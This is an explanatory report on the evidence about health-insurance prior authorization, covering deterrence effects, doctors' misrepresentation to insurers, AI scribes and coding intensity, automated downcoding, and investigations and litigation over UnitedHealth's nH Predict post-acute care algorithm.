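Requiring prior authorization reduced the share of people who took a drug by 26.9%. Refusals probably explain a minority of that reduction. Suppose 100 people would take a drug without prior authorization and about 73 take it with the requirement. If insurers reject 4% of requests, the rate that Brot and colleagues prefer, 73 approvals imply about 76 requests, so insurers refused 3 people and 24 never had a request. At a 15% rejection rate, the top of the range in earlier studies, insurers refused about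 13 people and 14 never had a request. Across these two rates, deterrence would account for roughly half to nine-tenths of the reduction. The calculation ignores repeated requests, but it agrees with the more favorable reading of the 1980s evidence, that review saved money mostly without refusing anyone.

Many of the missing requests may not reflect a doctor's judgment. Brot and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 83% of requests began only after the patient encountered the restriction, typically at the pharmacy counter. They suggest that some patients who learn at the pharmacy that they need approval never go back to the doctor.

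Prior authorization reduced drug spending by about $96 per member per year, or 3.6%. Spending on substitute drugs offset little of the savings because the substitutes were much cheaper.

The paperwork cost about $10 per member per year, based on an industry survey that put the cost of each request at $18.53 for the doctor's office and $3.95 for the insurer. Doctors bear about four-fifths of the $10, although AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the evidence for policymakers, describes it as the insurer's cost alone. The estimate leaves out the patient's time. Even so, with 15% of requests rejected, the paperwork would have to cost around $200 per request to cancel out the savings.

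The effect of prior authorization on health is unknown. The central estimate is that requiring it for all of a patient's existing drugs reduces deaths that year by 3.1%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 20.1% fall to a 13.8% rise. A rise near the top of that range would matter far more than the financial effects.

It is harder to tell whether the lost care was low-value. About half of the people who did not get the restricted drug took another from the same class, as insurers intend, and the other half took nothing from that class. It is somewhat reassuring that patients with five or more chronic conditions replaced 79% of their lost use with a substitute, compared with 38% for patients with none. Restrictions also had smaller effects in classes where Brot and colleagues expected large benefits, such as heart drugs and antipsychotics. But effects were slightly larger for drugs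 that Britain's cost-effectiveness agency recommends than for those it advises against, although that comparison is imprecise.

Brot and colleagues used people's responses to drug prices to estimate the value of the drugs that patients went without. If prior authorization turns away those who value a drug least, patients would have paid about $56 per member per year for what they lost, less than the $86 saved after paperwork costs. If it turns people away at random, they would have paid $207, more than the savings, so the case for this kind of review depends heavily on whom it turns away.

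It also depends on which drugs insurers restrict. They mostly chose expensive drugs that few people take, so relatively few patients needed the paperwork. When Brot and colleagues simulated prior authorization for all the drugs that plans covered without restrictions, the administrative costs exceeded the savings, and 91% of the people who gave up a drug took no substitute. An insurer might still gain from such broad review, because it pays only $3.95 of the $22.48 cost of each request.

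### Whom the paperwork turns away

*Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) looked directly at who loses treatment when Medicaid plans require prior authorization for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) drugs. In Pennsylvania, one plan required it only for children under 6, another only from age 18 and a third only from 21. The study compared patients just above and just below each cutoff, since little else about them should change within a month. It used other plans in the state to check for changes that affect everyone at those ages.

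Across the three cutoffs, prior authorization reduced the use of ADHD drugs by 14.7% and spending on them by 13.7%, or about $1 per plan member per month. Patients who got a drug waited 2.4 days longer on average. The effect on use lasted several months but shrank, perhaps because doctors and families learned how to get approval.

Alpert and Sun then obtained the plans' approval criteria through public records requests. The main criterion was an ADHD diagnosis. Patients with the diagnosis should have been approved if their doctors asked, so Alpert and Sun attributed any fall in that group's use of the drugs to the hassle of applying. Use fell 17.6% among patients with a recorded or predicted diagnosis and 24.2% among other patients. The first group accounted for about 81% of the total reduction because most people who take these drugs have the diagnosis.

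Successful screening accounts for only part of the remaining 19%, since patients without a diagnosis faced the same hassle as those with one. If hassle reduced use by 17.6% in both groups, screening explains only the extra 6.6 percentage points among patients without a diagnosis, or about 5% of the overall reduction. That is a bad result for review as a way of finding unnecessary care, but it probably overstates the problem somewhat. Alpert and Sun had to predict some diagnoses with a machine-learning model, and a diagnosis was not always enough for approval, because the plan with the cutoff at 21 also required proof that preferred drugs had failed. When they narrowed the group to patients with prior drug use or a relevant specialist, the effect got smaller but did not disappear.

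At the age-6 cutoff, the number of children taking ADHD drugs did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but spending fell 16.2%. The plan had restricted Vyvanse, an expensive branded drug, while leaving some cheaper ones unrestricted, and doctors switched patients to those. At 18 and 21, when plans restricted most or all of the drugs, there was almost nothing to switch to, and use fell by 10.6% and 29.4%. How well review worked seems to have depended on whether patients had an easy alternative. The study did not track the health of patients who went without the drugs or estimate the cost of the doctors' time.

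### Audits after payment

Medicare audits also rely on deterrence, with apparently better results. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) examines a large program that checked for unnecessary care and reclaimed the payments for it. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing rather than from reclaimed payments.

Shi found no evidence of harm to patients whom hospitals would have treated if not for the audits. This suggests that hospitals mostly cut low-value care. The finding is more useful for judging effects on health than anything the Part D study could offer, but it does not prove that there was no harm.

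Hospitals bore a substantial part of the cost of the audits. *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (Shi 2021), an early draft of the audit study, estimated that hospitals spent $173 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Medicare itself spent about $34 to $42, which brings the total to a little over $200. The equivalent for drug prior authorization in Part D is about $100. The published version adds that hospitals' costs came mostly upfront and included technology for judging whether care was necessary, so the cost per dollar saved should fall over time.

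One plausible reason audits target waste better is that a form takes a doctor the same effort whether the patient's case is strong or weak, so a busy doctor may skip it for both. The expected cost of an audit is higher for a weak case, at least if the auditors are competent, so a hospital has reason to drop its weakest cases first, and it can see the full medical record when it decides. By this reasoning, an AI system that penalized requests more or less at random would deter good and bad care alike, even if each refusal were easy to reverse.

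Brot and colleagues also distinguish hurdles that extract information from hurdles that are merely tiresome. They cite work by Gandhi and Shi on physical therapy, where the benefits came mainly from monitoring and not from the burden. That differs from the ADHD result, so the balance between screening and hassle probably varies a lot by service.

### Where review clearly removed waste

Medicare's prior authorization program for repetitive, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides is the best example. Improper use of these rides was well documented. According to AcademyHealth, an evaluation covering 1.7 million people compared states that introduced prior authorization with similar states that did not. Spending on the rides fell 77%, and total Medicare spending on these patients fell 2.4%. The evaluators detected no worsening in the measures of health and access they tracked. The fall in total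 spending means that other care did not absorb the savings, whereas it seems to have done so in some of the 1980s programs.

Skin substitutes, bandage-like products for wounds, show what can happen without review. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans restricted the products and spent about 93% less on clinically similar patients. This was not an experiment, and the private plans may also have paid lower prices or steered patients to different doctors, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

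Both cases involved a narrow service with known overuse and a cheaper alternative. AcademyHealth notes that insurers use prior authorization much more widely. If one large insurer's rules applied to traditional Medicare, they would put a quarter of Part B spending (mainly doctors' services and outpatient care) under review and affect more than 40% of patients each year. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, and we can learn little about most of them from the evidence on ambulance rides.

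In cancer treatment, prior authorization delayed care where there was no obvious waste to remove. Kyle and Keating, whose study AcademyHealth summarizes, followed Medicare patients who were already stable on an oral cancer drug when their plan began to require prior authorization. Compared with similar patients whose plans made no such change, they waited about 10 days longer for their next refill, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high. If few patients would otherwise have stopped, a sevenfold rise in the odds could still mean a modest number of people. But because these patients were already stable on the drug, it is hard to see what a new review could have revealed that would justify a 10-day delay.

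Removing review does not reliably restore the care it deterred. When state Medicaid programs dropped prior authorization for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, prescriptions rose in one study, but a larger analysis of 23 states found no substantial change overall.

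## Surveys and billing data: how doctors and hospitals responded

Some doctors responded to utilization review by dropping requests, while others changed the facts in the requests they submitted. For *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, Wynia and colleagues (2000) mailed a questionnaire in 1998 to a random national sample of 1,124 practicing doctors, and 720 (64%) replied. It asked about three tactics for getting needed care covered: exaggerating how sick a patient was, changing the billing diagnosis, and reporting symptoms the patient did not have. Of the doctors who replied, 39% said they had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often in the previous year.

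Fewer doctors told the bolder lies. Relias Media's *Study* reports that 28% had exaggerated severity, 24% had changed a diagnosis and 10% had invented symptoms. Relias Media's *AMA* notes that only 28% said they had never used any of the three, which leaves another third who had done so rarely.

Doctors who believed that good care required gaming the system had 3.7 times the odds of doing it, though some may have adopted the belief to justify the habit. The odds were 2.4 times as high among doctors whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer, 1.7 times as high among those who felt rushed during visits, and 1.6 times as high among those with more than a quarter of their patients on Medicaid. Worry about prosecution for fraud made no detectable difference. Petersen's *Health Fraud or "Covert Advocacy?"* quotes Wynia and colleagues' conclusion that enforcing the fraud laws "will not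 alleviate this." That goes a bit too far, because gaming the system may itself make doctors worry more about prosecution, which could hide a real deterrent effect.

The 39% figure is also less reliable than it appears. The true share would be 25% if none of the doctors who ignored the questionnaire gamed, and 61% if all of them did. People tend to underreport their own dishonesty, even by mail. A doctor who exaggerated a few times a year could count the same as one who did it every week, so the survey doesn't measure what share of requests were false. "Needed" care meant care the doctor thought necessary, a judgment that auditors had often disputed.

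Of the doctors who gamed, 54% said they did it more often than five years earlier. Managed care had spread quickly over those five years, so this fits the idea that tighter review causes more gaming, but it relies on the doctors' memory of how often they used to do it.

### Lying and appealing

For *Lying for patients* (1999), Freeman, Rathore and colleagues described six cases to 169 internists and asked whether the internists would deceive the insurer to get the care approved.

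| Case | Willing to deceive |
|---|---|
| Coronary bypass surgery | 57.7% |
| Surgery to restore blood flow in an artery | 56.2% |
| Intravenous pain medication and nutrition | 47.5% |
| Screening mammogram | 34.8% |
| Emergency psychiatric referral | 32.1% |
| Cosmetic nose surgery | 2.5% |

The doctors came from eight metropolitan areas, four with a lot of managed care and four with little, and willingness to lie was highest where managed care predominated. Eight areas are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause. Willingness was also higher among doctors who spent less time in practice, which suggests that some who said they would lie would not do so about a real patient, since lying about a hypothetical one carries no risk.

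In a later mail survey, Rachel Werner, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues asked a random sample of 1,617 doctors whether they would accept an insurer's restriction, appeal it or misrepresent the facts. Most (77%) said they would appeal, 12% would accept and 11% would misrepresent. According to Relias Media's account of the study, Werner said doctors were more inclined to lie when the illness was more serious, when an appeal took hours instead of minutes, and when the odds of winning were poor. The effect of a burdensome appeal was small overall but clearer for patients with severe angina.

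The options doctors were given probably explain much of the gap between 58% and 11%. When doctors can appeal, few prefer to lie, but more do as the appeal gets slower or less likely to work.

The public reasoned in much the same way. *Support for physician deception of insurance companies* (2003) reported that 26% of 700 prospective jurors surveyed at a Philadelphia courthouse thought the doctor should misrepresent the patient's condition. Among the 27% who believed doctors had too little time to appeal, half favored deception, which implies that only about 17% of the others did.

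Insurers' staff sometimes told doctors what to say to get approval. In Medical Economics' *Managed care*, a doctor recounts a 45-minute phone call about a CT scan that ended when the clerk volunteered that "headache" would get it approved. In the magazine's survey, 32% of internists and 10% of pediatricians admitted to misleading insurers about diagnoses.

### Diagnosis inflation in billing data

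Billing data, unlike surveys, record how often a diagnosis appears, but they don't show whether the patient had it or why the doctor chose it.

Hospitals were inflating diagnoses on a large scale before AI scribes were common. Insurers usually pay a hospital more for a patient with complications, and a multistate analysis cited in Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* estimated that this kind of upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practices. A hospital that records an extra diagnosis gets more money for care it has already provided, whereas the doctors surveyed by Wynia and colleagues wanted insurers to cover care that patients would otherwise go without. Both practices make an insurer's records a less accurate guide to how sick its members are.

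An increase in recorded diagnoses can also reflect more complete records. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied a large urban hospital's trauma department and found that overworked doctors generated less revenue per patient, plausibly because busy doctors leave things out of the chart. This can be true even though rushed doctors have also been found to game the rules more. A doctor short of time may exaggerate one patient's condition to avoid an appeal and forget to record a real complication for the next.

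### How inflated records hurt honest doctors' patients

Suppose an insurer covers an operation for patients whose pain is at least 7 on a scale of 10. Some doctors report the true score and others add 2 points, so the insurer also pays for patients whose pain is really 5 or 6. When it notices that scores have risen, it raises the cutoff to 9. Patients of the exaggerating doctors now need a true score of 7, as the insurer first intended, but patients of the honest doctors need a 9, so those with a 7 or an 8 are denied an operation they should have had.

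The insurer could avoid this if it knew which doctors exaggerate, but an honest 9 on a form looks the same as an exaggerated one. Every honest doctor also has a stronger reason to start exaggerating. If they all do, the outcome for patients is the same as it was at the start, except that their medical records are wrong, which may mislead the next doctor.

No one knows how often this happened, because no study has followed a gamed criterion from one version to the next. Individual losses are easier to find. A fertility patient in *How much is a child worth?* had paid $1,450 for an X-ray of her uterus and fallopian tubes. The billing department offered to resubmit the claim if her doctor changed the reason from infertility to something like endometriosis. The doctor refused, and the patient was not reimbursed. If her plan excluded infertility care, the insurer owed her nothing, but a patient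 with the same plan whose doctor agreed to change the reason would have been reimbursed.

Doctors can also respond to payment disputes by refusing patients. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020) found that insurers did not pay for 19% of Medicaid visits after the first claim. By following doctors who moved and practices that operated across state lines, they showed that doctors refused Medicaid patients more often in states where billing was harder, and that this difficulty mattered more than the fee. The later version of the study, *Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, puts the average cost of lost payments and extra billing work at 17.6% of a visit's value in Medicaid, 4.7% in Medicare and 2.4% in private insurance. In the 1998 survey, 31% of doctors said they had at least sometimes not offered a patient a useful service because the plan didn't cover it, so some patients missed care without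 being told about it.

### AI scribes and the price of a visit

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. Doctors bill office visits on a five-level scale of complexity, and a fuller note can justify a higher level.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement. It followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom took up an AI scribe, and compared how each group's billing changed. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price services and which were worth about $32 each in 2025. Scribe users billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week, or about $3,044 a year. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. Insurers denied their claims no more often than before.

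Most of that money probably came from the extra patients. The study's totals suggest roughly 10 to 15 visits a week per physician, so 0.04 RVUs per visit accounts for only 0.4 to 0.6 RVUs of the weekly 1.81. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a similar figure from another study, in which extra visits brought in $167 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year.

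Other estimates are much higher. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collected several from hospitals and the companies that sell scribes. Another comes from an evaluation of the vendor Suki's product, reported in Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account of a private workshop of insurers, hospitals, investors and officials.

| Where | Change reported with scribes | Comparison with non-users |
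|---|---|---|
| UCSF (Holmgren and colleagues) | About $3,044 a year per physician | Yes |
| Six health systems, 2018–2024 (Trilliant Health) | Share of visits billed at levels 4–5 up 7 to 12 points for existing patients and 12 to 20 for new ones | No |
| Riverside Health (Dai and colleagues) | Billed physician work up 11% | None given |
| Texas Oncology (Dai and colleagues) | Diagnoses per visit up from 3.0 to 4.1 | None given |
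| One Suki customer (Peterson Health Technology Institute) | About $12,000 a year per provider | None given |

The Trilliant figures are especially hard to attribute to AI. They start in 2018, years before most of these tools spread, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Across all physician offices, the share of existing-patient visits billed at level 4 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without AI.

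Insurers see a bigger problem in hospital billing. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that a rise in patients coded as complex cost its plans $942 million from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after bowel surgery, which software can pick out of a single lab result. The association found no matching change in treatment. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that an earlier Blue Cross analysis of maternity claims found the same pattern. In that analysis, many patients never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment for the condition on the bill.

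The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026), vendors said their tools correct years of incomplete records. Both sides could be right. A patient may have mild anemia that needs no treatment, so the diagnosis is accurate but the insurer pays more for the same care. The $942 million also covers the whole rise in complex coding, and the analysis doesn't isolate the part that AI caused.

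Investors, insurers and providers agree more widely in private than in public. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that all three groups considered it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity." The UCSF result supports the view that scribes increase coding intensity, but it doesn't show a large effect per visit or establish whether the higher bills were accurate.

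### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have started to respond by using software to pay for visits at a lower level than the doctor billed. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. Advisory Board puts the average difference at about $50.

This resembles the rising pain cutoff. A large hospital system with a scribe has a long note to defend each claim, while a small practice that never inflated its claims may have only four typed lines. Dai and colleagues also expect insurers to cut their base rates. Late adopters would then miss the temporary gains and be paid fees set as if everyone had received them. The Peterson report notes that practices without these tools tend to be small, rural and independent. The harm to them is still a forecast, and the report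 says the effect of downcoding on total costs is unknown.

Unlike a denial, downcoding takes money from the doctor after the visit, so the patient has already had the care and may even owe a smaller share of the bill. The risk to the patient is that doctors will stop accepting an insurer that is too much trouble, an effect Dunn and colleagues measured. Several insurers paused or withdrew downcoding policies after protests from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI-driven downcoding.

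### Software on both sides of the request

A typical practice completes 39 to 45 prior authorizations per physician each week and spends about 13 staff hours on them, according to an American Medical Association survey that *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) cites. That is 17 to 20 minutes per request. Software that drafts the request could save most of that time and leave doctors with much less reason to hold requests back.

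Much of the money that prior authorization saves in Medicare's drug plans comes from people not requesting approval. If drafting a request takes seconds, many more requests will be submitted, and insurers will have to refuse them openly to keep their savings. That could be a serious problem for insurers, but it would be better for patients who needed the drug, because they can appeal a refusal.

There is little evidence that this is happening. At the Peterson institute's workshop in January 2026, several participants described "bot wars," in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. One provider said the queue kept growing because bots "don't get tired of asking questions." Participants also worried that AI-written justifications would raise approvals and spending. These accounts are anonymous and come from people with products to sell or budgets to protect. The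 institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the software was included. Mello and colleagues called the situation an arms race in a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, but they also wrote that concrete evidence on how well these tools work "remains scarce."

Optum Rx's own figures are the most encouraging. It reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. Such tools could also help during the visit. If a doctor asks for 18 physical therapy sessions and the guideline supports 12, the software can approve 12 at once and list the information the insurer needs to consider the other six. Expanding their use will be hard because insurers disagree about what to review. Of more than 5,000 procedure codes that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from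 all four.

Patients have their own tools. In *AI vs. AI*, Vollers (2025) describes businesses and nonprofits that help people contest denials and medical bills, including Sheer Health, which has an app. Rogin, Mufson and Immell report in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* that fewer than 1% of denials of in-network claims in Affordable Care Act plans in 2023 led to an appeal, so these services have a lot of room to grow.

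Robert Wachter, who chairs medicine at UCSF, predicted that "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*. Mello and colleagues describe a less obvious risk. Tools that pick out winnable appeals may rely on the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has always refused to reverse denials of some service, doctors would appeal those denials less, and the insurer would benefit from its past refusals.

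### Gaming as a check on insurers

The best argument that gaming was a useful check is that doctors surveyed by Freeman and colleagues were most willing to lie where a wrongful denial would do the most harm. The share willing to do so ranged from 58% for bypass surgery to 2.5% for a nose job. For a patient with a serious illness and a willing doctor, gaming probably helped more than the right to an appeal that took months.

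But a successful lie helps one patient and leaves the bad rule in place for everyone else. It also distorts the insurer's records. When a patient wins an appeal, the insurer has at least one record of a case its criteria got wrong, but when a doctor changes the diagnosis, the insurer records a patient who met the criteria, which makes the criteria look better than they are. Patients were also protected only if their doctor was willing to lie, and doctors were defending their own judgment of what was necessary, including any waste in it.

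AI scribes seem likely to preserve the distortion in medical records while removing much of the check on it, because software that finds a billable anemia in a lab result does so whether or not the patient is at risk of losing care. Tools that draft appeals are more promising. If doctors lie partly because appeals are slow, as Werner's survey suggests, they should lie less when an appeal takes two minutes and has a decent chance of success.

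Scribes may also make some lies easier to catch, because the visit is recorded. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. When a doctor invented a symptom in 1998, there was no recording to check the note against.

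## What audits and investigations found in insurers' algorithms

Insurers told state regulators that their software approves requests and that people make nearly all the denials. Auditors, Senate staff, journalists and patients' lawyers have examined how some of these systems work, and some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

A lawsuit's complaint shows only what the plaintiffs hope to prove. Judges assume its factual claims are true when they decide whether a case can go ahead, so a decision to let it proceed adds little evidence for those claims. A leaked or internal document is stronger evidence because it shows what employees planned or told each other, though the company may never have acted on it. Official findings drawn from a company's own data can establish how often it refused care, but not how often those refusals were wrong. An independent reviewer has to reread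 a random sample of the files to establish that.

### The Inspector General's file review

In 2022, the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, published a review of a sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Physicians reread the case files and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. With a sample that size, the true share is probably between 9% and 17%. In a separate sample of refusals to pay for care already given, 18% were wrong.

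The best available estimate is that 13% of denials were wrongful. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, notes that this rate would mean 84,812 wrongful denials in 2019. Insurers denied about 3.4 million requests in 2022, so the same rate would mean about 440,000 wrongful denials that year.

The result is better for insurers than their reputation suggests. About seven in eight denials were correct under Medicare's rules, and at the 2022 denial rate of 7.4%, wrongful denials would amount to only about 1% of requests. But errors were especially likely in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. Insurers often claimed these patients could manage with cheaper care. In traditional Medicare, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average in 2022,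 compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

The audit provides a baseline for judging claims that an algorithm is wrong most of the time. However, it did not separate denials that involved software from other denials, so it cannot show whether algorithms made errors more common.

### nH Predict

nH Predict forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

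The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The complaint cites reporting by the health news site STAT. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the output as estimates of how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need, how much function they will regain, and what help they will need at home.

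About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who decide whether to end coverage. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

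Even on that account, coordinators use the forecast to help choose when to review a patient's stay. At that review, they either approve more days or refer the case to a physician. The forecast can therefore influence when a physician considers ending coverage, even if the physician never sees it. One forecast that the Senate subcommittee obtained appears to predict that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied coverage on day 17. This is a single case from the patient's side, so it is weak evidence of how often denials coincide with forecasts.

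The complaint's most damaging allegation, which cites STAT, is that managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and disciplined or fired those who did not. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this.

For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. No forecast of an individual's recovery is that accurate, so the target would make more sense as an average over many patients, though still a very tight one. Suppose a coordinator has 30 patients a month whose needs average exactly 16.6 days, with a standard deviation of 8 days. Her monthly average would be within 1% of the forecast by chance only about 9% of the time, so to hit the target regularly she would have to change how long patients stay.

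A forecast is also a poor limit on an individual patient's coverage. If five similar patients need 10, 14, 16, 20 and 23 days, a forecast of 16.6 days matches their average exactly, but ending coverage at that point would cut off two of them before they are ready.

### Denial rates at UnitedHealthcare and CVS

The Senate subcommittee asked the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers for their post-acute care denial rates, which regulators did not collect separately. UnitedHealthcare's rates changed the most.

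| UnitedHealthcare prior authorization requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

These figures cover initial denials, before any appeal, and come from the company's own data, so the increase is well established. The overall denial rate that the public could see did not show it.

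It is much less clear whether nH Predict caused the increase. The figures cover requests to enter a facility, but the main allegation about nH Predict is that it cut short the stays of patients already there. Denials also rose for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. If the company is right, something else must explain at least that part of the increase. But the ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities coincided with naviHealth taking over those requests, and 2022 was its first full year of managing them.

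An internal presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the slide was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. But the company said in its 2026 court filing that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then.

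A model described in the minutes of another UnitedHealthcare committee could approve a request automatically or send it to a reviewer, but could not deny it. In early tests, reviews got faster and denials went up, which shows that a tool can raise denials even when it cannot issue them. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That may be true, and if so the model was correcting mistaken approvals. The committee tentatively approved the model in May 2021, and the minutes that the subcommittee describes mention no independent check of the extra denials.

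CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, provides clearer evidence of a cost target. According to the subcommittee:

- CVS calculated that denying prior authorization for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018.
- It introduced an AI program in 2021 to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, and within seven months projected more than $77 million over three years for an expanded version.
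- In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorization rose 57.5% from 2019 to 2022, while enrollment grew about 40%. The denial rate alone would not have shown this increase in review. The subcommittee's staff selected these examples from 280,000 pages and had a political interest in the outcome, but the numbers are the companies' own and are hard to dismiss.

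Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have demanded more records from all three insurers after further Inspector General reports on post-acute denials, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth admits that he had physical therapy that July, that it later stopped covering his care, and that appeals on his behalf followed. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the nH Predict algorithm replaced doctors' judgment. The company called the allegations "unfounded" and said that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used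 faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

Medicare patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had done so, but Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The complaint alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process so that no case ever completed it. If that was true, further appeals would have been futile.

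In the same ruling, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces most state law on these plans. The two remaining claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, are based on a statement in the plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions. The case is therefore about whether software made decisions that the company had promised its staff and physicians would make. A verdict for the patients may not establish that any particular denial was medically wrong.

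The evidence that the company has to hand over may matter more than the verdict. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce records on:

- the goals and expected benefits of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians
- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth
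- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, going back to November 2017
- oversight of the tool by the company's internal AI review board.

The personnel records should largely settle whether the 1% target existed. UnitedHealth had also agreed to provide data on how many notices it issued telling patients their coverage was ending. Those counts measure the alleged harm much more directly than the Senate's admission figures do. Elkins later gave the company until April 29 to finish handing over the material, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

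The patients want compensation partly for premiums they say were too high, because the plan used software in place of the promised review. UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defense far too late. Elkins allowed the defense on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and extended the deadline for the patients' expert disclosures to October 14. When UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on September 4, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether nH Predict had denied anyone care.

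### Why 90% is not an error rate

The plaintiffs open their complaint by claiming that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate," a figure often repeated in news coverage. They base it on a later allegation that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the denials *that patients appeal*. They make this allegation "upon information and belief," the phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove but do not know directly. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than its own plans.

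An overturn rate covers only appealed denials, and patients appealed fewer than 10% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2022. If insurers deny 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100, and 90 of the appeals succeed, the overturn rate is 90%. But the error rate across all 1,000 denials could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if every one was wrong.

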